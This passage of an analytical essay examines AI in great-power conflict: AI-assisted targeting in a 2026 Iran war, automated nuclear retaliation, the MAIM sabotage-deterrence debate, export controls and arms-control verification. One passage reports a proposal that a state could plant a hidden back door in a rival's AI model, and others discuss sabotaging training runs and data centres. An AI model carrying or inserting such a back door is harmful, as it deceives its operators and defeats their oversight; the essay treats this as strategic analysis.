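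The Cuban missile crisis shows that the effect of an AI adviser could depend heavily on how leaders used it. Most of Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike at first, and he took most of a week to settle on a blockade. AI might have suggested the blockade on the first day, but it might also have produced a detailed bombing plan within the hour, leaving less time for second thoughts. Its advice would not have accounted for the tactical nuclear weapons that Soviet troops already had in Cuba, because American intelligence did not know about them.

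Leaders may also defer to a machine because they have no time to check its output. In March 2003 the computer of an American Patriot missile battery identified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The crew formally made the decision, but they had very little opportunity to find the computer's mistake.

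### The pace of AI targeting in the Iran war

The 2026 war on Iran provides some evidence about speed. American forces used Maven, a system built by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps select targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total reached 13,000 within a month.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time available to check each one depends on how many people shared the work and when they started. If 20 teams had shared it, each could have spent nearly half an hour per target, and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

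On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and according to other counts most of the dead were children. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, describes the basic error as an old kind of mistake: no one had adequately updated the intelligence record after the site changed.

How much AI contributed to the Minab strike is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Investigators reportedly blamed a combination of outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance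 on AI, according to Bloomberg's account as summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), though that headline mentions only AI.

Even if Petraeus is right about the final decision, AI's role is still in dispute, because the person who approved the strike may have trusted a recommendation based on an old record. A similar mistake in a war with China could be far more dangerous because China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American forces quickly destroyed many of the launchers as conventional targets, Chinese leaders might think they were losing their nuclear forces before diplomats could explain.

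### Why a state might automate retaliation

The main precedent for automated retaliation is still Perimeter, the Soviet system often called the "dead hand". By most accounts, Soviet leaders would have switched it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

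A leader who expects such a system to retaliate even after his death can be more patient, because he has less need to launch on an uncertain warning. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it did little to deter an American attack. Perimeter also relied on sensors and communication links that could fail, and replacing the bunker crew with AI would remove the people best placed to notice a failure.

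Whether automation makes a state safer depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a government thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a rival will try to destroy its leadership. An automated system would cut that to 0.1% but add a 0.2% annual chance of launching by mistake. The system looks worthwhile because the total risk falls from 1% to 0.3%. But if the true chance of attack is only 0.1% and the system cuts it to 0.01%, the total risk rises to 0.21%, about double the risk without the system. The rival also faces the risk of a mistaken launch, which comes to about 6% over 30 years.

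A government that exaggerates the threat could therefore make itself less safe by automating. Golden Dome might encourage such automation. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that states worried about American missile defences may come to see automation as necessary to their ability to retaliate. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. It did not explain how much of the process a machine would control.

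Some American analysts want an AI-enabled dead hand for the United States too, partly to make its threats more credible. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they leave people less control. Having less control would also make the threats harder to call off after a false alarm.

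## Would a great power sabotage or strike a rival's AI programme?

A government that fears a rival's AI could try to stop the AI instead of automating its own retaliation. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that great powers would do this. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and hoped it could deter a bid for AI dominance much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

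### The argument for MAIM

A country whose rival is about to build a superintelligence has reason to act before the project succeeds, because its survival is at risk whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control, and the AI may threaten everyone, including the rival, if it doesn't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, predict that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects."

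They expect the response to escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If that failed, it could attack data centres and power supplies, and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down before the next.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM both as the way great powers already deal with each other by default and as something governments should strengthen. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates these claims. He restates the prediction as three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

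1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will attack or sabotage the American programme.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

If so, the United States will not develop superintelligence alone. The recommendation also needs an argument that the safest likely path is for both countries to develop AI slowly while each remains able to sabotage the other.

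Delaney gives the premises probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying them gives roughly a 25% chance that MAIM will delay AI by at least six months. The result would be 39% if every estimate were ten points higher and 15% if every estimate were ten points lower. He counts the second premise as true only if attacks cause the six-month delay. This excludes cases where China's threat works so well that it never has to attack, so his figure may understate the chance of successful deterrence.

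### Does China expect to lose everything?

The argument for the first premise is that AI could speed up its own development, so a small lead could grow quickly. The leader could turn that lead into an economic and then a military advantage that no one could match. Fearon replies, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that a nuclear-armed state could still resist coercion by threatening nuclear use, however advanced its rival's AI. That would limit what the leader could gain.

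China's response depends on what its leaders expect from AI, and they do not seem to expect the most dangerous outcome. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. He still thinks the premise is likely to hold, because he expects China's understanding of AI to improve greatly in the next few years.

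It is hard to accept that MAIM already describes how states behave. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, asks why no one had yet seen threats or sabotage against AI progress beyond export controls. Covert sabotage could have gone unreported, but a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that intelligence agencies already have reason to spy on rival AI projects, and military hackers to prepare attacks on data centres. This is probably true, but governments never order many of the attacks that their agencies and militaries prepare.

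Russia may have a stronger motive than China to sabotage or strike a rival's AI programme, because it has little hope of catching up by itself. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Russia also has a nuclear arsenal, so it is dangerous to leave it out of a theory about the United States and China.

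### Could a rival recognise the danger in time?

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", when a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without human researchers. They think this is the most plausible route to AI dominance, and that it would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

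Suppose a rival needs two months to discover the recursion, one month to decide how to respond and another to carry out a cyberattack. It would have ample time to intervene if the recursion took a year, but would be far too late if the recursion took six weeks. A rival that expects to be too late has reason to move its red line earlier, when the evidence of danger is weaker.

It is also hard to tell when a rival has crossed the red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this with a nuclear attack, which gives the victim a clear event to respond to. AI companies can automate research one task at a time, so there may be no single day when it becomes fully automated. For example, the doubling in Anthropic's pace that METR found came while people were still running the company's research.

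MIRI points out that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. A model trained to write software may also turn out to be good at AI research, and developers can improve it considerably after the main training run. A foreign spy would have to judge the model's capabilities from outside, perhaps from the messages of engineers who disagree with each other.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no one has taken down the American power grid. But both sides would know within minutes if the grid collapsed, even if they disagreed about the proper response, whereas with AI they might disagree about whether anything had happened.

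Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a related objection in a RAND commentary the same month that the MAIM proposal appeared. They argued that if neither side can tell when the other's AI becomes dangerous, each will grow more suspicious, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." Hendrycks and Khoja think this criticism applies to any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but a government that has publicly promised to attack dangerous projects will be under more pressure to act on a doubtful intelligence report.

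Their remedy is to let rivals inspect each other's projects. MIRI finds the argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade a state to accept inspections, but rivals need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Rivals could instead threaten another target, such as the power grid, but a state might well treat that as blackmail. MIRI would rather set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can see more easily.

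### How much time would sabotage buy?

Frontier AI looks easy to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most developers have weak security, and if part of the supply chain for the best chips fails, there are few alternatives. Fixing these weaknesses would take years and slow AI development.

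But attacks on software may achieve little. Developers track a model's performance during training and save copies as they go, so they can go back to a copy from before the sabotage. A worm that destroyed hardware could do more, but operators might limit the damage by turning off the power. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

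Sabotage might have a larger effect by making a model hard to trust. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim that it had. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes until engineers had checked it, and engineers have no reliable way to rule out a well-hidden back door.

Damage from a physical attack would take longer to repair. If a programme's speed is proportional to its computing power, destroying a fifth of its computers would stretch a year's work to 15 months. To cause the six-month delay in Delaney's definition, an attacker would have to destroy a third of them and prevent the owner from replacing any until the work was done. A company could also make up part of the loss by diverting chips from its paying customers.

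In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. The strikes badly disrupted two of Amazon's three groups of data centres in the Emirates. Amazon keeps these groups apart so that one fire or power failure will not disable them all, but an attacker can choose to hit more than one.

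These were wartime attacks and did not aim to stop an AI programme. Iran was also firing at nearby countries that had no nuclear weapons. China would have to reach data centres spread across the American mainland, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney considers a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. Part of that setback would come from wrecking the electricity grid, so Washington would be unlikely to see the explosion as a limited attack on AI.

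A delay can still matter when the leader is only slightly ahead. The American lead in public models is about three months, so a six-month setback to American companies alone would put China ahead. The United States would then have the same reason to sabotage Chinese AI.

In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. If each side lost 30% of its speed, a ten-month path to a new capability would take about 14 months, and a three-month lead would grow to more than four. Sabotage would then give more time for safety research, but the same country would still lead. MIRI's account draws on only a few exercises, and sabotage did not stop AI development in any of them.

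#### Why delay may not deter

Sabotage can slow a project without deterring anyone from starting it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose a government values success at 100 and puts the burden of racing at 5, and sabotage would stop the project 80% of the time. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15, compared with zero for holding back. Sabotage would have to work at least 95% of the time before racing was worth no more than holding back.

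A threat to do further harm would change the calculation. If the government also expected a punishment worth −20 to it, racing would be worth −5. MIRI therefore expects MAIM to drift from stopping AI projects towards punishing the countries behind them, which carries a much greater risk of escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state that insisted on racing. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, and refusing to negotiate after repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. They may be too confident about the last point, since a state that fears attack would protect its data centres whether or not it wanted to dominate anyone.

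### Would the victim back down?

The United States has good reason to settle with China. Delaney argues that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about achieving a decisive strategic advantage, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would be more likely to escalate.

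American leaders might also think China was bluffing, or fear that giving in would look weak. China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. A series of small attacks could make its resolve more believable, which is one reason Hendrycks and his co-authors favour gradual escalation.

Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war than open sabotage, but it is also less useful for sending this message. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because an AI company can fear sabotage without knowing who might do it. But if American engineers think a software bug caused a failed training run, or blame Russia, they will not learn that China wants them to stop. If China makes its responsibility clear, the American government may feel it has to retaliate.

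Overt strikes would be far more dangerous. Most Chinese missiles that can reach the American mainland carry nuclear warheads, so American officers could not tell from a launch that China was attacking a data centre with conventional explosives. Data centres may also serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use missiles than cyberattacks, which states already regularly use against each other.

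Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts included years of sabotage without a war, but air strikes and a much wider war followed. Iran also could not threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation. For rivals that can make that threat, the comparison supports covert interference much better than it supports bombing.

Mazarr also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction. The Cold War balance was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas under MAIM each side must stay ready to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently. They see MAIM as a stopgap for some years, until states can build something more stable, and prefer it to an unrestrained race. Mazarr would instead have each side make its own society more resilient and promise not to attack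 the other's AI.

### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

MAIM mostly concerns a state that is falling behind. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) also considers a state that already has AGI and wants to stop others from getting it. The paper sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies them to three scenarios. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks more generally.

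This difference makes sense. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, when its rival's AI might still fail or prove less useful than expected. A state that already has AGI knows more about what the AGI can do, and might use it to lower the cost of an attack, for example by hacking a rival's data centres instead of bombing them. In the earlier bargaining example, AGI could lower its owner's cost of war from 8 to 2, which is enough to make a state attack when it would otherwise wait.

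The clearest historical monopoly was the American one on atomic bombs. The United States let it end without attacking the Soviet Union, partly because Soviet conventional forces were so strong. A state with a monopoly on AGI could similarly be deterred by its rival's existing forces, particularly if they included nuclear weapons. It would also have to keep interfering with the rival's programme for as long as it wanted the monopoly to last.

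Leaders' beliefs about AGI affect these risks before anyone builds it. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for government advisers: they want officials to understand how powerful AI may become, but convincing them may make them more willing to attack. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating AGI's military potential. He concedes that its government will struggle to do this, because AI companies attract investment by making large claims.

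### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Even a frightened rival will attack only if it expects attacking to be better than the alternatives. Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Most of his proposals could apply to either the United States or China.

#### Denial

To make an attack less likely to succeed, a state can disperse its data centres, hide them, defend them against missiles and hackers, or keep spare capacity in allied countries. It has to pay for most of this before it knows whether anyone will attack. It also has to protect researchers, power lines and chip factories, since an attacker can target whichever is weakest.

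Strong defences may not deter very cheap attacks. Suppose a hacking operation costs $5 million and has only a 1% chance of causing a delay that the attacker values at $1 billion. Its expected benefit is $10 million, so the attacker should still try, unless it fears being caught.

A state can go further and attack the forces that threaten its AI programme. Mueller counts this as a form of denial, but it could start the war the state was trying to avoid.

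#### Punishment

The threat of retaliation is probably enough to prevent large attacks on American or Chinese AI. Crippling the American AI industry by force would take many strikes, and China would risk an American conventional or nuclear response. Small attacks are harder to deter, because a government may not be able to prove who was responsible or may decide that the damage isn't worth a war.

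Retaliating only against the attacker's AI industry may also be too weak. A state losing the AI race might accept damage to its own second-rate programme in exchange for damage to the leader's. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook to capture a queen.

#### Reassurance

A state may also attack because peace looks intolerable. Mueller cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they expected to lose the race to AGI decisively. The United States could try to make its lead less threatening by sharing some technology or being open about what it was doing. Mueller doubts that this would quickly win Beijing's trust, since people who already suspect another country's motives tend to notice whatever supports their suspicion.

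China might be content to follow the United States in AI. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which Chinese companies let the Americans do the expensive early work and then use AI more effectively. China would then want spies inside American companies much more than it wanted saboteurs. Sabotage might also expose the access those spies depend on.

#### Where the three conflict

Some of these measures work against each other. A supporter of MAIM would want data centres to remain open to attack, because a state whose AI programme is vulnerable cannot easily use it to dominate others. Delaney lists policies this implies, such as building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security would also help criminals and foreign spies steal models, including spies from states with no interest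 in a balance with the United States. Mueller notes that the American government would have trouble arranging the right amount of vulnerability, because private companies own most of the infrastructure and much of it is duplicated.

Better ways to identify an attacker have fewer drawbacks. They would make threats of punishment more believable without giving either side a new weapon, and could stop a government from blaming a rival for an accident. Spare capacity also threatens no one directly, but it would weaken MAIM by making sabotage less effective.

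### Export controls as denial without force

The United States already tries to slow Chinese AI without attacking it. Since October 2022 it has restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy as an effort to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models, and warns that it could lead to conflict.

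Chinese companies got around the controls by renting chips in other countries. To prevent this, a new American rule has, since 19 November 2026, required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) say that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent any chips abroad.

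If Moonshot released a model every year instead of every six months, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. This would add three months to its average gap with the frontier, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as it is now. Each model might also be worse, because Moonshot would have less computing power. A rule that stopped Moonshot from renting chips abroad could therefore cause a substantial delay without destroying anything, though Moonshot would still be free to buy Chinese chips.

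Four years of chip controls have not stopped Chinese developers from staying close behind American ones. But the controls may matter more if AI starts doing most AI research, because a country with fewer chips could run fewer copies of a model to do that research, even if it stole the same model its rival uses.

A government can lift export controls in return for a concession, but it cannot undo the bombing of a data centre. China also knows who imposed the controls and what it might offer to have them removed. Covert sabotage is a poor way to bargain because the target may not know who carried it out.

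Export controls can provoke an attack. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, which depended on them, and Japanese leaders chose war before their reserves ran out. China is in a much better position than Japan was, since it makes some of its own AI chips and has leading AI companies. But factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips. The less access China has to those chips, the less it would lose if a war over the island destroyed the factories.

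## Which AI capabilities could rivals agree to limit?

Unlike export controls, which slow only one side, a joint limit would slow both, so each side would have to prefer mutual restraint to a race. Each would also need a way to check whether the other was complying. Rivals have often wanted a limit but failed to agree on how to verify it.

### When does restraint beat racing?

The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear arming as a simple example of a prisoner's dilemma. Building a bomb costs 1, and a country that has one before its rival can take 2 from the rival. If the rival doesn't build, a country gains 1 by building and nothing by holding back. If the rival does build, the country loses 1 by building too and 2 by holding back. Both countries therefore build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. The essay contrasts this with the decision to *use* nuclear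 weapons, which is a stag hunt because each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too.

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out which of these games the AI race resembles. In its model, two countries each choose between cautious development and racing (putting speed ahead of safety). One country is certain to reach AGI first, and it gets a payoff of *A* while the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either country races, both also lose *c*, the harm from dangers such as losing control of the AI.

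Racing alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds *c*, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, but mutual restraint can hold if *c* is larger.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, so the gain from racing alone is 0.25 × 80 = 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff for two levels of danger.

| | *c* = 10, rival is cautious | *c* = 10, rival races | *c* = 30, rival is cautious | *c* = 30, rival races |
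|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| **Race** | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

When the loss from the danger is 10, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 50 each instead of the 60 they would get if both were cautious. When the loss is 30, caution is the better reply to a cautious rival, but racing is still the better reply to a racing one. A larger loss would not change the reply to a racing rival, because in this model a single racer creates all the danger.

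The payoffs also imply that a country should be cautious if it thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is greater than the gain from racing divided by *c*, the loss from the danger. That threshold is 20/30, or about 67%, when *c* is 30, but only 20% when *c* is 100. Strong evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore make up for some weakness in verification.

But both countries have to believe the evidence. The model assumes they agree on the danger. If Washington rates the danger at 30 and Beijing rates it at 10, Beijing will race, and Washington will race because it expects Beijing to.

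Restraint is easier if the countries can respond to each other over time. In another version of the RAND model, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and a country that sees its rival race can start racing in the next. Racing secretly then helps only if AGI arrives before the rival reacts. If that chance is 10%, and the countries' other returns are the same either way, the gain of 20 shrinks to 2, and a danger of 10 is enough to sustain restraint. If the chance is 60%, the gain is 12, and restraint fails at the same level of danger. The model probably overstates how easy cooperation is, because it assumes that the rival catches up as soon as it reacts, while a real year of secret work could leave a lasting lead.

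*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. Root starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do wonder weapons and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation. The two RAND papers disagree about repetition, but in both, a large shared danger favours restraint.

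Governments would also have to restrain their own companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that if the market is large enough, companies will race to build AGI even when they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating can also reveal enough to help the other side win a war or an arms race. A state could address fears of cheating by letting inspectors look everywhere, but the other side could then use what they saw against it. Sometimes no level of monitoring is both enough to deter cheating and safe for the state being inspected, so the two sides keep arming even though a deal would save them money.

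AI could make this harder by speeding up cheating, as a simplified version of their model shows. Suppose a secret weapons project costs 1 a year and has a 10% chance of succeeding each year. Success is worth 100, but the cheating state loses a deal worth 20 if the weapon appears or the other side discovers the project first. To deter cheating, the other side needs at least a 39% chance of detecting an unfinished project each year. If AI doubles the project's annual chance of success to 20%, the other side needs a 94% chance. Inspectors would have to look much more closely, and would learn more secrets.

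Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one "from one source or another". Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so a limit would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help against Germany.

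A state may refuse inspections even when it is not cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors before the 2003 war because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors who searched his palaces for weapons would also have learned how his guards protected him. Similarly, a country that keeps foreigners out of its data centres may be hiding a dangerous project, or may just be protecting its models from theft.

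Careful design can sometimes make inspections effective without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile facilities, then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. A sensor at one factory could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

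### Is AI in a "dead zone"?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace much of this problem to two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely. When integration is high, a close look exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Their study covers 24 technologies, including these:

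| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships: limits that states could check without inspectors |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no limits |

Rivals can sometimes agree to limit a technology that they could not limit earlier. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted inspections to tell them apart, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, and the two countries agreed to limits that they could check by satellite. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change,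 while Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on the missiles having become easier to recognise.

As spacecraft became better at docking with each other, a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because neither side could rule out hidden weapons without inspections that would expose other secrets.

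Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in the "dead zone" for arms control, among technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. To check what a general-purpose model is for, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. That access might reveal a great deal about a country's whole economy and armed forces, whereas a visit to a nuclear reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements, such as neutron readings, while experts have no equally accepted test of what an AI model might do.

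This is a strong argument against treaties that allow civilian AI and ban military AI. It is weaker against a limit on the compute used to train any model, because inspectors would not have to judge the model's purpose. Such a limit would also hold back useful civilian AI, so governments would accept it only if they thought the shared danger was large.

#### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe propose keeping AI-enabled weapons recognisable rather than limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form a cartel with common rules for military systems, which might require each system to carry a cryptographic watermark or run on special chips. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow these rules to get military AI from its members.

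Companies might join to keep their access to government customers. American chemical companies had a similar reason to take part in the chemical weapons ban, because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

This plan is weak because a watermark identifies only the systems that carry one. A state could use an unmarked copy of a commercial model for military planning, and commercial and military AI are already hard to separate. In 2024 Anthropic announced that it had put its commercial model Claude on a top-secret government system to help assess nuclear risks.

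Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states would have strong incentives to cheat. They think a cartel could work only if any secret lead would be brief and bring no large advantage, and if the rules did not expose companies' secrets. These conditions may hold for gradual improvements to drones and missiles, but they would not hold for an AI breakthrough that quickly gave one country a decisive strategic advantage, which is the kind of advance rivals would most want to limit.

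### Why would the leader accept a limit?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to destroy them once international controls were working. Under the plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bombs first and setting up controls later. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support it was never adopted.

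Each side's preferred order of steps would have left the other exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Inspectors might also have found targets for American bombers. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have lost its monopoly before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb.

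Even if the United States had destroyed its atomic bombs, it would still have known how to make them, so it could have rebuilt its arsenal faster than the Soviet Union could have built its first. A country leading in AI would have the same trouble making a convincing offer to limit its capabilities. It could delete its best model in front of inspectors and still know how to train another.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. The defences needed large radars that took years to build and that satellites could easily see, so neither country had to admit inspectors. Both also kept enough nuclear missiles to retaliate if the other cheated.

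The treaty could have saved the United States more money than the Soviet Union, even though it seemed to help the Soviet Union more because the United States had the better technology. Suppose the Soviet Union could cancel $10 billion of American defences with $3 billion of extra missiles. Without a limit, the two countries would spend $13 billion without changing the balance between them. A limit would save the United States $10 billion and the Soviet Union $3 billion.

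Washington was also giving up a missile-defence system that it might never have finished, since a 1969 attempt to stop the programme had failed in the Senate on a tied vote. In return, the Soviet Union accepted a temporary freeze on long-range missile launchers, which it was adding quickly while the United States was not. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the ABM Treaty served disarmament, stability and advantage at once. Americans who disagreed about what arms control was for could therefore support the same treaty.

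States have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an article in War on the Rocks. President Nixon signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

An American president might similarly trade part of a lead in AI or missile defence for limits on China's nuclear build-up. A lead of a few months may be easier to trade than one of ten years, because it will probably disappear anyway. But leaders will have little interest in giving up a lead of a few months if they think it could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

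### Scoring the capabilities

Some of the capabilities most relevant to the military balance are much better suited to a limit than others. In this table, visibility means how much an outsider can see without the other side's help, and symmetry means how equally the capability threatens the rivals. A high score always favours a limit.

| Capability | Distinguishability | Visibility | Symmetry of threat | Danger from third parties |
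|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Codebreaking | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Biological design | Low | Low | High | High |
| Weapons research | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Finding nuclear forces | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Missile defence | High | High | Low | Low |
| Automated launch | High | Low | High | Medium |

These judgements are rough, and adding them up would be misleading. States can sometimes limit a capability they cannot see if cheating would bring little gain.

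**Hacking.** Limits on AI hacking would be hard to agree on, because a model that finds software flaws for a company to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker, and because states keep their access to rivals' networks secret. All the great powers depend on vulnerable networks, which gives them a shared reason to accept limits, but the United States has the strongest models and may see less reason to do so. Criminals threaten all of them, so the best prospect may be a joint rule on who can use the most capable models. Such a rule would not restrict the states' own hackers.

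**Codebreaking.** A limit on codebreaking research would be hard to verify. Cryptographers test a cipher by trying to break it, so defensive and offensive research look the same, and satellites can't detect a mathematical discovery. Rivals rely on much of the same mathematics, but whoever breaks a cipher first gains at the others' expense. Criminals could also use a published method if they had enough computing power. A state that can change its encryption has less need for an agreement.

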